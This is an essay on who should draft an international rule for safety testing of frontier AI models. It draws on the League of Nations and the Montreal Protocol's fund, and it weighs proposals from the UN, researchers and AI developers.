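Legislators seldom attend talks on AI declarations, though a binding testing rule would need their votes. American history suggests that including them could help. President Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace conference in 1919, and the Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which set up the League of Nations. In 1945 the American delegation that helped write the United Nations Charter included senators from both parties, and the Senate approved the Charter by 89 to 2. American opinion had changed in between, so the senators' presence doesn't fully explain the result, but inviting a few legislators takes little effort.

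Government safety institutes would run or check many of the tests, and their advice is valuable because they don't sell models. But their position is less secure. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes within two years of the Bletchley summit, as later summits moved away from safety. Britain's institute also tests only the models that companies choose to submit, so its staff might hesitate to propose a rule those companies dislike.

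Few states without a frontier developer could defeat a testing rule today. A company trying to escape the rule would have to move to a country with enough computing power, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that the global North has 75 percent of the most powerful supercomputers and Africa less than 1 percent. They also warn that a gap in any one country's rules could become a danger to everyone, which becomes more plausible as data centres spread. A few states without a frontier developer control something developers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of machines that print the most advanced chips. The harm test covers every state without a frontier developer, because an engineered disease wouldn't stop at the borders of the countries that build models.

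Civil society groups can expose a company that skips its tests, though they cannot block or enforce a testing rule. Some of their researchers know as much about evaluation as the institutes do. The groups are unelected, which weakens their claim to speak for the people at risk, although many of those people also live under governments that were not freely elected. Publishing each draft for comment, as the chairs of the European code did, lets the groups be heard without treating them as representatives.

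### A small group first, or everyone at once

Two or three governments would draft a testing rule under the refusal test, compared with nearly two hundred under the harm test. Anyone who accepts both tests has to decide which to apply first.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observed that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be a rational strategy. States that want close cooperation can set a demanding rule among themselves and admit others later, which can lead to deeper cooperation than if everyone had drafted the rule together.

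Suppose nine states disagree about how long outside experts should have to test a model before its release, and want 12, 10, 8, 8, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 weeks. If all nine write the rule by majority vote, they settle on the middle preference, six weeks. Now suppose the four strictest states start alone, agree on eight weeks, and require a two-thirds vote of the members for any later change. When the other five join, they can't lower the figure, because they have five votes and need six.

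The small start succeeds only if those five would rather accept eight weeks than stay out. If they stay out, they can write their own rule, and the median state among them wants four weeks. Four states would then test for eight weeks and five for four weeks, whereas a broad start would have produced six weeks everywhere. The split is safer if all the developers are in the four strict states and can't leave, and less safe if they can move to the other five.

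Starting with a small group also causes resentment, as India's long refusal to join the cybercrime convention shows. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh object to AI rules written by "small cliques", arguing that when rich countries set the standards first, latecomers pay more to comply and governments trust each other less.

AI poses a further difficulty for the strategy Downs and colleagues described. Their founders are the states that most want strict rules, but a testing norm needs the states with frontier developers, which may want it least. Willing states without such developers could write an excellent rule that applies to almost nobody, while the states with jurisdiction over the right companies might agree on very little. The strategy looks most promising if some states both want strict rules and have frontier developers, and if outsiders know from the beginning how they can join.

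### How the ozone treaty won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol is a well-known example of a treaty that started small and later took in states that had refused it. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it, according to *Montreal Protocol*, a short history by the French economics museum Citéco. By 2009 it had 196 members.

The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, but it guaranteed them no money. China and India refused to sign. Pfluger (2010) explains in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that this endangered the treaty because the two countries, though they used only a small share of the chemicals, had 35 percent of the world's population and fast-growing demand. According to one projection, growth in China, India, Brazil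 and Indonesia could double the 1986 output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, even if all four obeyed the Protocol.

China sent observers to one of the early talks, a working group in Rome in May 1986, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Afterwards its ministries disagreed about joining the Protocol. The State Planning Commission feared for economic growth, and the chemical ministry worried about newly opened factories. The ministry responsible for refrigerator makers wanted to join because members could not trade the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the text guaranteed money and technology.

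China proposed an international fund at the first meeting of the Montreal Protocol's members, in Helsinki in 1989, and lobbied for it with India. The members met again in London in June 1990. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists China and India among 42 states that attended although they hadn't joined the protocol. At that meeting, the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to switch to safer chemicals, and strengthened the promise of access to new technology. China joined in June 1991 and India in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries joined in the year after the London meeting.

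The London meeting also made the treaty stricter. It set a date for ending CFC production and added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Montreal Protocol*. The depth objection suggests that drafters who admit reluctant states will have to weaken the rule, but the drafters in London largely avoided that trade-off by paying those states.

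The case is weaker evidence that drafting itself changes conduct. China and India won the money while helping to draft the new text in the same negotiation, and the trade ban was already pushing them to join. Pfluger considers the payments the dominant reason for both countries. Zhao and Ortolano agree about China, but add that it wanted to appear responsible and that its environment agency wanted a larger role. On these accounts, China's role in drafting mattered because it changed what the treaty offered.

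China's later record fits that reading. It missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, improved its methods partly to obtain more of the fund's money, and met the treaty's binding limit on CFCs for 1999. But when Zhao and Ortolano wrote in 2003, China had ratified none of the four later amendments, although it was a full member and governments had adopted one of them in Beijing. The main obstacle was methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification. Ratifying would have made China eligible for more money to test substitutes, but this time the money wasn't enough. Including China's diplomats in the negotiations did not secure ratification, because domestic bodies that the rule would have affected still objected.

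The payments also had to continue. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and some specialists suspected that rich countries had slowed their contributions once developing countries had joined. The budget grew from $160 million for 1991 to 1993 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows that governments were still considering how much the fund would need for the following three years.

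Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy this bargain. It required clearly defined, affordable payments and a threat of economic sanctions, and few problems allow both. The precedent also fits AI badly because China and India, which could have defeated the ozone treaty, wanted what the fund offered. A fund for AI safety might offer computing time, access to models and help with testing, but this would appeal mainly to states that can't defeat a testing rule. Fairness might still justify the expense. The United States and China would each instead want proof that the other was testing too.

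### What rivals and companies might do to the text

If the United States and China both help write a rule, they may agree on one that requires very little of them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to give up that control, so the statement probably required little change. A rule on testing AI models could also require little if each government promised to test its own companies' models and then decided for itself what counted as passing.

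Leaving a rival out doesn't solve this, because a stricter rule would still not bind it. Drafters could instead limit the rule to dangers that both sides fear, such as a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and avoid subjects on which one side's loss is the other's gain. There is some common ground, since the shared monitoring of frontier models and cross-border testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend resemble the work of the Western institutes. Willing states could add a stricter protocol that binds only themselves. They could also publish a record of who proposed which wording. That wouldn't stop a government from weakening a clause and then staying out, but it would show the others which concessions they had made without gaining its participation.

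The worry about including companies is that they will write rules they already meet. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials meant to restrain it. The companies' record since 2023 only partly supports this worry.

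Governments can use companies' knowledge while officials or independent chairs write the text. Developers can explain how they test, disclose where their tests have failed and estimate what a requirement would cost. Velasco and colleagues suggest making companies observers if only states can be members. Under this arrangement, however, officials without experts of their own can't tell whether a company is exaggerating the cost. A government that wants to learn from developers therefore needs a capable testing body before the talks begin.

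### Who would draft under current proposals

Before the February 2025 summit in Paris, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing the AI summits into two tracks. On one, a core group would negotiate on the most advanced AI. Members would qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expertise or regulations, and the group would periodically review these criteria. Velasco and colleagues suggested 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, but none from Africa or Latin America. On the other track, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

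These criteria cover refusal, enforcement and knowledge well, but they leave out harm. A country outside the core group could discuss AI's benefits but would have no say in how developers test models that might endanger its people. Velasco and colleagues do want the summits to address the concerns of the global South. Letting every state comment on the core group's drafts would fit their design and fill much of this gap.

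Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh start from universal membership. Their framework, dated November 2025 and posted to a research archive a year later, isn't a government position. They recommend a platform mandated by the UN General Assembly, with hearings to scrutinise how it reaches major decisions. States' duties would vary with their wealth and technical ability, and governments could act together in an emergency to suspend hazardous research. The framework meets the harm test far better than the summit proposal does, but it leaves open how 193 governments would agree on such strong powers. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments discussing the subject at a 2024 UN summit had little interest in an ambitious institution and less in funding one.

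The groups behind the two proposals overlap. Zeng is also one of the summit proposal's 30 authors, though according to its text, not every author supports every recommendation. Contributors to the Chinese-led framework include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and academics from Britain and Germany.

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, which could help prepare a text. But a year is short compared with the ozone negotiations, in which governments needed two years to get from the general convention of 1985 to the Montreal Protocol, and three more to agree on the fund. A universal negotiation on Guterres's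 timetable would probably produce general principles and leave testing limits for later. That could still be useful if, as with ozone, a stricter agreement follows quickly.

Developers have also made proposals. In late November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

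Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI's suggestion a few days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Few outsiders could have made that criticism with the same authority, so the exchange is a good argument for hearing from several competing developers rather than one. But it gives little reason to let them settle the matter, since the public would bear much of the harm from a badly chosen limit and governments would have to enforce it. An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors, and competition law might stop rivals from agreeing to slow down.

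Governments could combine parts of these proposals by having the United States, China and the EU negotiate the testing rule while safety institutes draft the technical annex and developers answer the institutes' questions. Other states could comment before adoption and join afterwards on published terms, much as 42 non-member states attended the London ozone meeting before deciding whether to join. If the United States or China refused to participate, the remaining governments could still require tests of any model sold in their own markets, but they would have little control over how a developer uses a model in its own country.
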